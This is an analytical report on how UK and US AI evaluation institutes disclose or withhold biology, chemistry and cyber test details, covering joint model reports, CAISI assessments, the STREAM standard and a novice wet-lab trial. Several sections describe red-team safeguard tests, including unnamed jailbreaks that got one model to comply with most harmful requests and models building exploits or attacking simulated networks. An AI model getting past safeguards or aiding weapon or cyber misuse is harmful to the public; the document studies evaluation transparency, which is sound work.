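Cybersecurity and biosecurity norms conflict when someone finds a weakness in a safeguard against biological misuse. A security researcher would normally publish the weakness after it is fixed, while a biosecurity specialist might prefer never to publish it. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for getting past the strongest AI defences. According to its Trends Report, biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, so such a technique could be relevant to those safeguards too.

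### Attacks that have already happened

The evidence about cyberattacks also differs because criminals and states are already using AI in them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers cyberattacks in section 2.1.3, which is about as long as its section on biological and chemical risks. Among developments since the previous edition, it lists growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, including by state-associated groups. The list's entry on biological weapons is about the extra safeguards that companies added after inconclusive tests.

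Neither entry is very specific. The one on cyberattacks names no group, victim or tool and gives no figures. At this level, the Report is no more detailed about cyber than about biology, and its biology section even names a toxin and two specialised tools. The entries differ in the kind of claim they make. Bengio and colleagues can report that attackers have used AI without describing a test, while for biological weapons they rely on tests and on companies' precautions.

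The evidence of real attacks comes from AI companies' security analyses, a form of threat intelligence (information about who is attacking and how). Each company decides which cases to include, and may leave some out to protect a victim or an investigation, or to avoid embarrassment. It also sees only attackers who use its own systems, so its reports would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately.

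## What the United States and other countries publish

In biology, American evaluators have mostly avoided the problem of hazardous detail by using tests that were already public. They can publish the design, the number of questions and every score because anyone can look up the questions. But these tests cover ordinary laboratory work, so a high score is only weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

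CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), took this approach in late 2024, when it and the UK institute tested two new models before their release. The two institutes published a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and another on OpenAI's o1 a month later (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They ran separate tests and wrote separate sections, so the reports show how two governments handled the same models at the same time.

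### One model, two decisions about biology

The US institute tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. It used five of the eight categories, or 1,166 questions. These cover DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The institute considered the first three categories the most relevant to biological risk.

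The UK institute published no biology results for either model. Both reports state that it is "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and neither explains why. The most likely reason is sensitivity, since the institute's leaders had written six days before the first report that the institute's results often contain sensitive material. But the tests could also have been unfinished, or too new for the institute to trust.

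The UK's AISI used the same sentence to withhold biology scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it had withheld only o1's scores, readers, including adversaries, would have suspected that o1 was more dangerous. But policymakers can't see either model's scores, and the scores that AISI published a year later don't solve this because AISI didn't name the models.

The US institute acknowledged that the evaluations "presented here" covered only practical research tasks, not "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". The words "presented here" leave open whether it ran other tests that it did not publish. Either way, neither institute told the public how much knowledge of biological weapons these models had.

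### What a public biology test can show

Because the test was public, the US institute could explain almost all of its method. The human baseline came from PhD-level experts, who could use outside software for the questions on sequences and cloning. The institute therefore gave the models similar software for those questions and listed every package. Unlike the models, the experts could also skip questions, so the institute made the comparison fairer by crediting them with the score they would have earned by guessing instead of skipping.

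Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and significantly worse in the other three categories. The o1 model matched the experts only on tables. When the institute asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 reached the expert level on cloning too. That category has only 33 questions, so each one changes the score by about three percentage points.

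In the o1 report, the US institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format made the models look better than they were. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores fell in four of the five groups of questions. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, and the institute printed two examples next to the correct answers. The examples show that the marking was strict, since so small an error might not matter to someone working in a laboratory.

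LAB-Bench is public, which avoids secrecy but makes it vulnerable to data contamination. Public tests like it also don't measure real-world risk, which policymakers care about most. The US institute was uncertain how o1's biology skills would translate into such risk, and it recommended laboratory uplift studies to find out.

### Cyber tests in the joint reports

Both institutes published cyber results. The UK institute used 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. It explained that public challenges come with data on how human competitors did, which helps to judge their difficulty, and that private ones can represent specific kinds of misuse and are less likely to appear in a model's training data.

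The reports describe six of the UK tasks in a line each and quote an example of the instructions, which is to find a flag at a given address. Publishing the instructions was safe because they contain almost no detail. The difficulty lies in the simulated computer system, which the institute did not publish. In biology, the wording of a question usually contains the whole problem, so an evaluator can't publish the question and keep the test secret.

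The US institute again chose a public test, Cybench, which consists of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. It gave each of five models ten attempts at every challenge and published all their success rates, along with the fastest human team's time on each challenge, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. This pattern gives policymakers a much better idea of what the models could do in 2024 than an average such as o1's overall score of 45%, which doesn't show it.

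Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of the models' attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might perform on real tasks of concern. The results section includes the scores but not these opinions, and the institute does not explain why. The opinions may have drawn on classified knowledge, but even a short public version would have helped readers interpret the scores.

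Detailed reporting also lets readers catch mistakes. In the summary of the o1 report, o1 scores 46% on the UK's apprentice-level tasks, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the results section it scores only 36% on the same 13 tasks. Readers outside the institutes can check these figures only because the report gives the number of tasks. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, 36% is impossible, because four tasks out of 13 is 31% and five is 38%. Six is 46%, so the summary is probably right. The 36% may belong to a narrower group of tasks on finding software flaws, for which the report gives the same figure.

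### Safeguard tests and unnamed attacks

Neither joint report has a section on chemistry. Chemical weapons appear only in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report, where both institutes tested whether people could get around the model's safeguards. They used a public set of harmful requests that includes a category on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The o1 report has no safeguard tests, perhaps because the version of o1 the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version.

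The findings were unfavourable to Anthropic. An attack that the UK institute had developed for an older version of the model worked unchanged on the new one. The model complied with 78% of the harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. The US institute had an AI model rate the helpfulness of the replies from one to five. For each of the four attacks the institute charted in detail, at least half of the replies scored four or more.

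The institutes withheld the attacks and gave them labels such as "Known Attack #1" and "Attack 1A". They did not state a reason, but the danger of publishing the attacks is obvious, since the model had been on the market for four weeks. The labels give limited protection, because the US institute disclosed that one of its attacks was a known public method, used without modification. A reader who wanted to misuse the model would learn that a working method was already on the internet, and would only have to try the likely ones. In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard. The institutes had shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release, but they do not report whether the company changed anything in response.

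The UK institute also avoided judging dangerous answers. For harmful requests, it measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate. Some attacks confuse a model, so that it agrees to help but gives poor advice. To check for this, the institute applied the attack to a public set of difficult but harmless science questions. The model answered 60.6% correctly without the attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack had barely affected its abilities. As with other benign proxy tasks, the model might still be wrong about weapons.

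### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's published reports from late 2025 and 2026 mostly assess Chinese models and compare them with American ones. When CAISI published its evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". The comparison between countries influences what the reports cover, and little of their content has concerned the risk of biological and chemical weapons.

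In December 2025, CAISI published a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report covered cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It also measured how closely the model's answers in four languages followed Chinese government talking points, and how often people had downloaded the model. It included no test of biological or chemical misuse and gave no reason for the omission.

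CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the same pattern. It covered five areas and included biology only in two general science tests that also cover physics and chemistry. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on one of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. These scores cannot show whether the model would help with a weapon, because the tests ask about ordinary science and CAISI does not give a separate score for biology.

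CAISI did keep some tests private, but it did so to make it unlikely that developers had trained on them, not because the tests were dangerous. It describes two of its nine tests as "held-out and uncontaminated". One measures abstract reasoning, and the other requires models to rewrite software in a different programming language.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's independent testing put the gap at about eight months. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The secrecy of tests explains only part of the difference between the two estimates, since the model also did poorly on a cyber test that CAISI built from publicly available challenges.

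### A biology test that measures refusals

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, includes a biology misuse test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and several other models "select sensitive biological queries" and measured how often each complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese models.

The test measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that answers a harmful request with instructions that wouldn't work could still count as compliant. Policymakers learn that GLM-5.2 is fairly willing to answer sensitive questions, but not whether its answers are accurate.

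CAISI published much less about this test than about the equivalent one for cyberattacks.

| Detail | Cyber safeguard test | Biology safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 30 | Not given |
| Topics | Listed by type of activity | "Sensitive biological queries" |
| How CAISI wrote the requests | Each has a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Not given |
| Results | Compliance and detail, with and without public attacks | Compliance and detail, with and without public attacks |
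| Reason for keeping the requests private | Not given | Not given |

CAISI has good reason to keep some of this private. It measured detail by counting relevant keywords in each reply, and a list of those keywords would be sensitive for the same reason as AISI's rubrics for dangerous protocols. The topics might also show what the government worries about. But publishing the number of questions would not help anyone build a weapon, and readers need that number to judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

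CAISI also did not describe how it wrote the questions, and this omission matters even more. Many sensitive questions in biology come from students and vaccine researchers. If CAISI's questions were openly malicious, a model that answered them had a serious fault, but if they were ambiguous, the American models may have been refusing legitimate requests.

Publishing the result carries some risk. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reports that it answers sensitive biology questions more readily than its American rivals. The same document shows that it does about as well as those rivals on a general science test. Someone looking for a capable AI assistant that is less likely to refuse harmful requests could use these two findings to choose GLM-5.2.

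Publishing a ranking of models by refusal rate probably adds little danger because, as CAISI points out, people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. A determined attacker therefore has little use for the ranking, though it may help a company choosing a model for its customers.

### A real browser and a simulated company

The American cyber reports are more specific than the UK institute's posts about simulated networks, because they name real software. CAISI uses ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version of the engine and must build the most powerful attack it can. Every flaw in the test already has a patch, which the model also receives. CAISI publishes the scores but not the models' attacks.

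The two governments used the same test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which an intruder can run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the UK institute's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

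The institutes published these findings on 23 July 2026. Moonshot AI planned to release the model for download by 27 July, so defenders had up to four days' notice that a downloadable model could take over a small, weakly defended network. The institutes also warned that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of the attacks. Such information is most useful when it is published early, even if attackers also learn what to wait for.

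The joint assessment does not cover biology or chemistry. The institutes say that the way they had to run Kimi K3 limited their choice of cyber tests, but this doesn't explain why they published nothing on other subjects.

Because ExploitBench is public, outsiders can also check the institutes' results. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gives it 24%. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and the joint assessment does not explain it. The institutes may have changed the settings or the amount of computing power. Another team could rerun the test to find out.

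### International reports

Governments have also tested models together in larger groups. On 17 July 2025, UK AISI announced the results of an international joint testing exercise. Its summary describes new methods for testing AI agents in areas including leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It does not mention biology or explain the choice of areas.

The exercise may have covered fraud and leaks rather than biology because testers can check for them with invented bank accounts and fake personal records, which every participating country can safely see. A serious biology test would require governments to show one another sensitive questions, and each has its own secrecy rules. The aim of the exercise was also to improve methods, for which the subject matters less. But a harmless biology task, like the UK institute's petunia task, would have avoided the secrecy problem,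 so hazardous detail is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, issued *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) through its committee on AI in November. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from organisations in Europe, Africa and elsewhere. The writers state that their conclusions do not represent the position of any country or institution, so the report is not a statement of the Chinese government's view.

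The report reviews other people's tests, incident records and expert assessments, as the International AI Safety Report does. Its executive summary sorts the risks into five areas: misuse and crime, the reliability of information, critical systems, effects on society, and catastrophe. The summary does not mention biological or chemical weapons. Its closest statement is a general one, that more capable AI "lowers barriers to high-risk activities". The report also excludes military uses of AI, but attributes this to its research focus and not to secrecy.

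The summary is more specific about governments than about weapons. The writers used 22 indicators and public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for certain tasks, including reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The writers want countries to coordinate their safety tests so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The joint reports of 2024 show how hard this is for biology, since even two close allies testing the same model did not publish results that could be compared.

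When the American and joint documents explain why a test is private, they mostly cite contamination rather than the danger of the contents. The table lists the most specific detail in each document. A blank cell means the document or summary gives no reason for what it leaves out.

| Country or body | Domain | Most specific detail published | Stated reason for omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, joint reports of 2024 | Biology | Public test questions; some of o1's wrong answers beside the correct ones | |
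| UK, joint reports of 2024 | Biology | None | |
| UK, joint reports of 2024 | Cyber | Short descriptions of six tasks; example instructions | Private tasks are less likely to be in training data and can represent specific misuse |
| US, joint reports of 2024 | Cyber | Public challenges, with o1's success rate on each | |
| US and UK, Claude 3.5 Sonnet report | Safeguards, including chemical and biological requests | Success rates of unnamed attacks | |
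| US, Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | Cyber and general science | Scores on each test | |
| US, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cyber and general science | Scores on each test | Two held-out tests are "uncontaminated" |
| US, GLM-5.2, 2026 | Biology safeguards | Rates of compliance and level of detail | |
| US, GLM-5.2, 2026 | Cyber | Real software with known flaws; number and type of misuse requests | |
| US and UK, Kimi K3, 2026 | Cyber | Real software with known flaws; progress through a simulated network | The way the institutes had to run the model limited the choice of cyber tests |
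| International exercise, UK summary of 2025 | Leakage of information, fraud, cyber | Subject areas | |
| World Internet Conference, executive summary of 2026 | Five broad risk areas | Risk categories | |

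## What readers can check when tasks and models are withheld

An institute can withhold its test tasks, the names of the models it tested, or both. AISI says it withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, because readers can learn something from a question about a dangerous procedure. They can't learn how to make a weapon from a model's name, so withholding names needs a different justification.

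### Colours, then no labels, then names

AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and described only as "released by major labs". In its progress report, AISI added that the models were publicly available and that it had tested them in April. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know the models' names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. The colours still let readers follow one model from test to test and see, for example, whether a model that does well in chemistry also refuses harmful requests.

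The joint American and British reports of late 2024 named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A year later, AISI published its Trends Report, which draws on research on more than 30 systems, without naming them. "We do not label specific models or companies," AISI wrote in the appendix, and it removed even the colours from the report. AISI named models again in 2026, when it published cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra in the title of a post about unsanctioned attacks and compared the model unfavourably with OpenAI's earlier ones.

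Whether AISI names the models it tested seems to depend more on the type of publication than on the date. It leaves names out of overviews of many models and includes them when it writes about a particular one. The subject also matters, since none of these publications gives a named model's score on AISI's own biology or chemistry tests. The joint reports did include biology scores for both models, but these came from the American institute.

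A specialist could often guess which unnamed model set a new record in the Trends Report, because AISI plots its results by each model's first release date and only a few leading models come out in any month. A minister or journalist probably couldn't. Even the specialist would be unsure of the version, because AISI tested later versions of some models but kept the original date on the chart.

### Possible reasons for leaving out names

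AISI says it wanted to show broad trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". That aim didn't require naming the models, but a chart with labelled points would show the trends just as well, and the explanation doesn't identify any harm from including the names.

AISI also compares developers in the same report without naming them, so readers learn that some companies protect their products badly but not which ones. In the section on safeguards, AISI reports that basic, widely available methods got past the safeguards on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to get past. It mostly attributes the difference to how much effort each company made. The UK government acknowledged in its press release that protection "still varies across companies".

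AISI may also have withheld model names because naming the least protected product would guide attackers to it. AISI does not give this reason in the Trends Report, but it is plausible because such a name would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. It also fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice against revealing some exploitable weaknesses.

However, the argument covers only the safeguard results. It doesn't justify hiding which model wrote the best laboratory protocol, unless that model is also poorly protected. It also assumes that attackers would have trouble finding the weakest product if the report didn't name it. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so if a widely available method defeats one company's safeguards, an attacker could find that product by trying the method on each.

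AISI has also named weakly protected models elsewhere, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Fear of guiding attackers may explain why AISI didn't name the models in its charts on biological misuse, but it is a poor explanation for leaving models unnamed throughout the report.

The appendix suggests a better reason, although AISI does not present it as one. AISI tested some models before their release, or with different safeguards from the public versions, and did not always adapt its testing software to each model. Ranking companies on such results could be unfair to some of them. AISI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, which give it access to unreleased models. Neither reason concerns weapons, and AISI could address the unfairness by printing the test conditions next to each name.

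Without model names, outsiders can't compare AISI's findings with those of the companies. If AISI had named the model with the best biology score, readers could have checked whether the developer's own biology results for that model agreed with AISI's. Naming the models with the weakest safeguards would also have let readers ask their developers what they planned to do. If AISI was worried about attackers, it could have named the models in the capability charts only, or waited to name the weakly protected ones until their developers had improved the safeguards.

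### How the STREAM standard works

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, offers a systematic way to judge what a report leaves out. Its authors work at organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had developed to analyse companies' reports on weapons-related tests.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and marked the test, how they brought out the model's full ability, the model's results, the human baseline, and the conclusions. Each criterion is worth half a point at its minimum level and one point at its full level. On the conditions of the human baseline, for example, a report earns half a point for stating how much time people had and what resources they could use, and one point if it also describes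 how the testers motivated them and how long a typical question took them.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion. They count only what appears in the report, so a link to a method published elsewhere earns nothing. They grade only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a perfectly described test that is useless.

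McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity specialists and changed or removed criteria that might require hazardous detail. They also accept redacted examples. In one invented question, they black out the name of a pathogen and the intended changes to it, but leave the rest of the instructions. Readers can still see that the question requires a full laboratory protocol, that a good answer contains about 600 words of steps, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

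If even a redacted version would be too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues' standard accepts a statement from an independent party who has seen the material. A developer that only writes "withheld for safety" gets no credit.

### What the standard found in company reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three members of the team, later applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those reports were published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most of the tests, two of the three graded the reporting independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

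They found that 16 of 23 criteria had been met at least partly by at least one company, and eight of those fully. (The total is lower than 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking.) But no company did nearly as well on any single test. On its best test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. None of the three printed an example question, described in full how it had brought out the model's ability, or explained what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

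A harmless detail, such as a test's format, can change how readers should interpret a score. OpenAI gave o3 an early, easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which each question has a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that the newer model was no better at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. To avoid the wrong conclusion, readers needed to know that the first format was easier than the recommended one and could hide a difference between the models, but they didn't need to see any virology questions.

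Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores that were already public and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the expert scores give readers evidence of how much the model knows, beyond its improvement over earlier Gemini models.

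### The Trends Report against the standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for developers, although they include institutes among the organisations that publish such reports. The table applies the standard's main requirements to AISI's biology and chemistry question sets in the Trends Report. The grades are this report's own interpretation and have no official status. Some rows combine several criteria, and other readers might grade a few rows differently.

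| Requirement | Grade | What AISI published | Could AISI safely publish the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that the test addresses | Unmet | General concern about people with harmful intentions | Yes, in outline |
| Score that would be worrying | Unmet | An expert baseline, but no threshold for concern | Yes |
| Example question and answer | Unmet | None | Yes, if harmless or redacted |
| Number of questions | Met | Over 280 in each set | |
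| Answer format and scoring | Partly met | Open-ended questions; no account of partial answers or refusals | Yes |
| Who wrote the marking criteria | Unmet | Not given | Yes, by qualification |
| Automated marker and its accuracy | Unmet | AI models marked the troubleshooting answers; accuracy not given | Yes |
| Model version and active safeguards | Unmet | A note that some versions differed from the public ones | Yes, though companies might object |
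| Methods for bringing out the model's ability | Unmet | General limitations only | Mostly, but not ways around safeguards |
| Model's scores and their uncertainty | Partly met | Best scores relative to experts; ten attempts per task; error bars on some charts | Yes |
| Number and qualifications of the experts | Unmet | Qualifications, but no number | Yes |
| Experts' scores and their uncertainty | Partly met | Average scores only | Yes |
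| Experts' time and resources | Unmet | Not given | Yes |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | Unmet | Not given | Yes |

AISI meets one requirement, partly meets three and leaves ten unmet. Most of the gaps have little to do with hazardous detail. The material that could help an attacker is a full account of the threat, the dangerous questions and their marking criteria, and ways around safeguards. AISI could keep all of that private and still improve its grade on the other 13 requirements.

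Some improvements would add only a few words to a report. For example, AISI describes the experts' qualifications but doesn't say how many experts there were, and the standard requires both for even half a point.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AISI. AISI links to posts about its methods, but the standard doesn't count them, and a readable overview of more than 30 systems can't include the settings for every model, though an annex could. AISI's result is also not unusual, since Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any test in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table leaves out criteria that make little sense for an institute, such as how long a company had to consider the results before it released the model.

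The standard's solution for sensitive material is harder for AISI to use because AISI can't be the independent party for its own tests. Its American counterpart, CAISI, or a panel of outside biologists could read AISI's secret questions and marking criteria, then publish a short statement on whether the questions are relevant to weapons and whether the marking is sound. Readers can't check either of these themselves, however many other details AISI publishes.

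### Novices in the laboratory

The lack of detail matters most for AISI's claim that, in its internal studies, novices with access to an AI model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". (A wet lab is where people handle chemicals and living material.) AISI adds that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and does not describe the tasks or the participants.

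A trial published two months later appeared to show something quite different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

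The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

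This doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also did better on some measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI finished this task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21.

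Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a large one. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

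### Reconciling the two findings

AISI's claim and the trial's result could both be true. "Novices can succeed" means only that at least some of them did, and 4 of 77 people completed the main sequence with AI. The claim fits the cell culture task better, because more than two-thirds of the people with AI succeeded, but so did more than half of the people without it. A reader who saw only the figure for people with AI might credit the AI models with successes that would have happened anyway.

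The table lists the facts that a reader would need in order to compare the two.

| Fact | Hong and colleagues | AISI | Would publishing it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Five harmless tasks, with exact criteria for success | "Hard wet lab tasks" | Possibly, if it closely resembles a dangerous one |
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates | "Novices" | No |
| Model | Named models from three companies, without the usual filters against misuse | "An LLM" | Very little |
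| Time and support | Up to 39 sessions; four hours of AI training; no help from staff | Not given | No |
| Success without AI | 6.6% for the main sequence; 55.3% for cell culture | Not given | Very little |
| Success with AI | 5.2% for the main sequence; 68.8% for cell culture | Not given | Very little |

The task is the only item that could be seriously hazardous to publish. But readers need to know roughly how difficult it was, because the two findings agree if it was about as hard as growing cells, and are much harder to reconcile if most of AISI's novices completed something like the whole sequence. AISI could indicate the difficulty without naming a procedure by stating how long a trained scientist needs for the task, or what share of biology students can do it after a term's practice.

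A small study can easily mislead. For example, if six out of eight novices succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%. Hong and colleagues cite the Trends Report among laboratory studies that are rare, very small (ten people or fewer) or short, but they don't say which description applies to AISI's work. AISI also doesn't say whether its novices had studied any biology, whereas half the participants in the Massachusetts trial came from biological subjects.

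The two findings might also differ because they involved different models. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its novices may have used better ones. If so, the two findings could be evidence of progress. But AISI may equally have used an older model, in which case better models couldn't explain its novices' success.

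Readers can easily overlook how much support participants received. People in the trial received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them to use the laboratory equipment. They also had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant items. If AISI gave its novices a written protocol, the right materials or occasional help from staff, far more of them would probably have succeeded, with or without AI.

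The two studies also seem to disagree about whether heavier use of AI helps. In the trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But the estimate favoured a benefit (odds ratio 1.39, range 0.71 to 2.73), so a moderate benefit like the one AISI may have seen is quite possible. AISI's finding could also have arisen without heavier use helping, if determined people both asked more questions and worked harder, or if people who got further with the task had more to ask about.

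AISI's other results fit the trial better. AISI found that models struggled to design a whole plasmid, and Hong and colleagues report that models often gave incorrect DNA sequences to people trying to assemble plasmids. Readers can see that both found a weakness in similar work because AISI described the kind of task and where the models failed, without naming the virus it had used.

AISI's study of written protocols found an odds ratio of 4.7. The same odds ratio in the trial would have raised success on the main outcome from 6.6% to about 25%, or 3.8 times as many people, but the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval is only 2.62 times. AI therefore probably helped the trial's novices much less with the full laboratory sequence than it helped AISI's novices with writing. The participants' opinions are consistent with this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any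 single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment.

The trial does not measure what a dangerous group could achieve, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Both the trial and the Trends Report predate the models released in 2026.

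### How the trial could publish so much

Hong and colleagues could publish their criteria for success, name their materials and release their analysis code because of choices they made before the trial. They used harmless materials for every task and made sure the tasks did not combine to make a dangerous product. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security then assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. AISI could use a similar board for its own laboratory studies, and the board could decide fact by fact what to release.

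The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board. Its 2025 scheme had recommended keeping the detailed methods of such studies private or within trusted networks. The trial's tasks were harmless, which probably justifies making an exception, although the Forum's member companies benefit from a reassuring result. Readers can take that interest into account because the researchers disclosed the funding and explained that the funders had no authority over the design. They can also check the result against the plan the researchers registered in advance.

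In December 2025, AISI wrote that it aimed to make more of its laboratory results available. Its two 2026 blog posts labelled "Chem-Bio" cover other subjects, so the results may still be unpublished, unless they appeared in a separate paper. AISI could release the most useful figures without naming the task. These are the number of people who tried and the number who succeeded, with and without AI, in the same form as the trial's 4 out of 77 and 5 out of 76.

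## How critics judged the level of detail

Most published commentary on these reports summarises them without judging them. For example, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), by the British technology trade association techUK, lists AISI's findings with page numbers but gives no opinion on the evidence. A limited search found no full review of the Trends Report or the 2026 International AI Safety Report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, Epoch AI, SecureBio, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND or Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter. Such reviews may still exist. The judgements found come mainly from trade sites, blogs and one academic paper that predates both reports.

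### Too little detail to check

Critics have made this complaint most carefully about AI companies. Ho and Berg, and later Reed and colleagues, went through company documents test by test, but no equivalent study of a government report turned up. Comments on the government reports are brief. AI CERTs, which offers professional certifications, says AISI's results are harder to attribute because it left about thirty models unnamed.

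Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* also mentions the unnamed models, yet calls the Trends Report the "most detailed evidence-based assessment" of advanced AI to date. That description is fair if "detailed" refers to breadth, since AISI covered subjects from chemistry to emotional dependence. But the joint American and British reports of 2024 described each test in much more detail.

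*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, calls for "wet lab studies on the real impact of AI on human uplift". Bengio and colleagues could not have met this request by printing more about existing tests in the International Report, because it asks for better evidence. They did mention that the Frontier Model Forum had helped to fund another uplift study, whose results were not yet available. This was probably the Massachusetts trial that Hong and colleagues published the same month.

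Some readers may want clearer conclusions rather than more detail. The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called the interim report of May 2024 the "world's highest-stakes literature review", which had found that AI was advancing very fast but had not established where it was heading. More detail about individual tests would not have settled that question, because the experts disagreed.

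The AI Security Institute's factsheet describes the Trends Report as an accessible summary that should "cut through hype and misinformation". Writing for a general audience is a good reason to leave out statistical settings, but not success rates. A specialist can estimate which success rates would fit an odds ratio of 4.7, but a minister probably can't, so an accessible summary needs the rates even more than a technical paper does.

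AISI can also reply that the people best placed to act already had more information, because it had shared its results within government and with AI companies. Sharing results this way helps officials, but not members of parliament or scientists who want to check what officials tell them.

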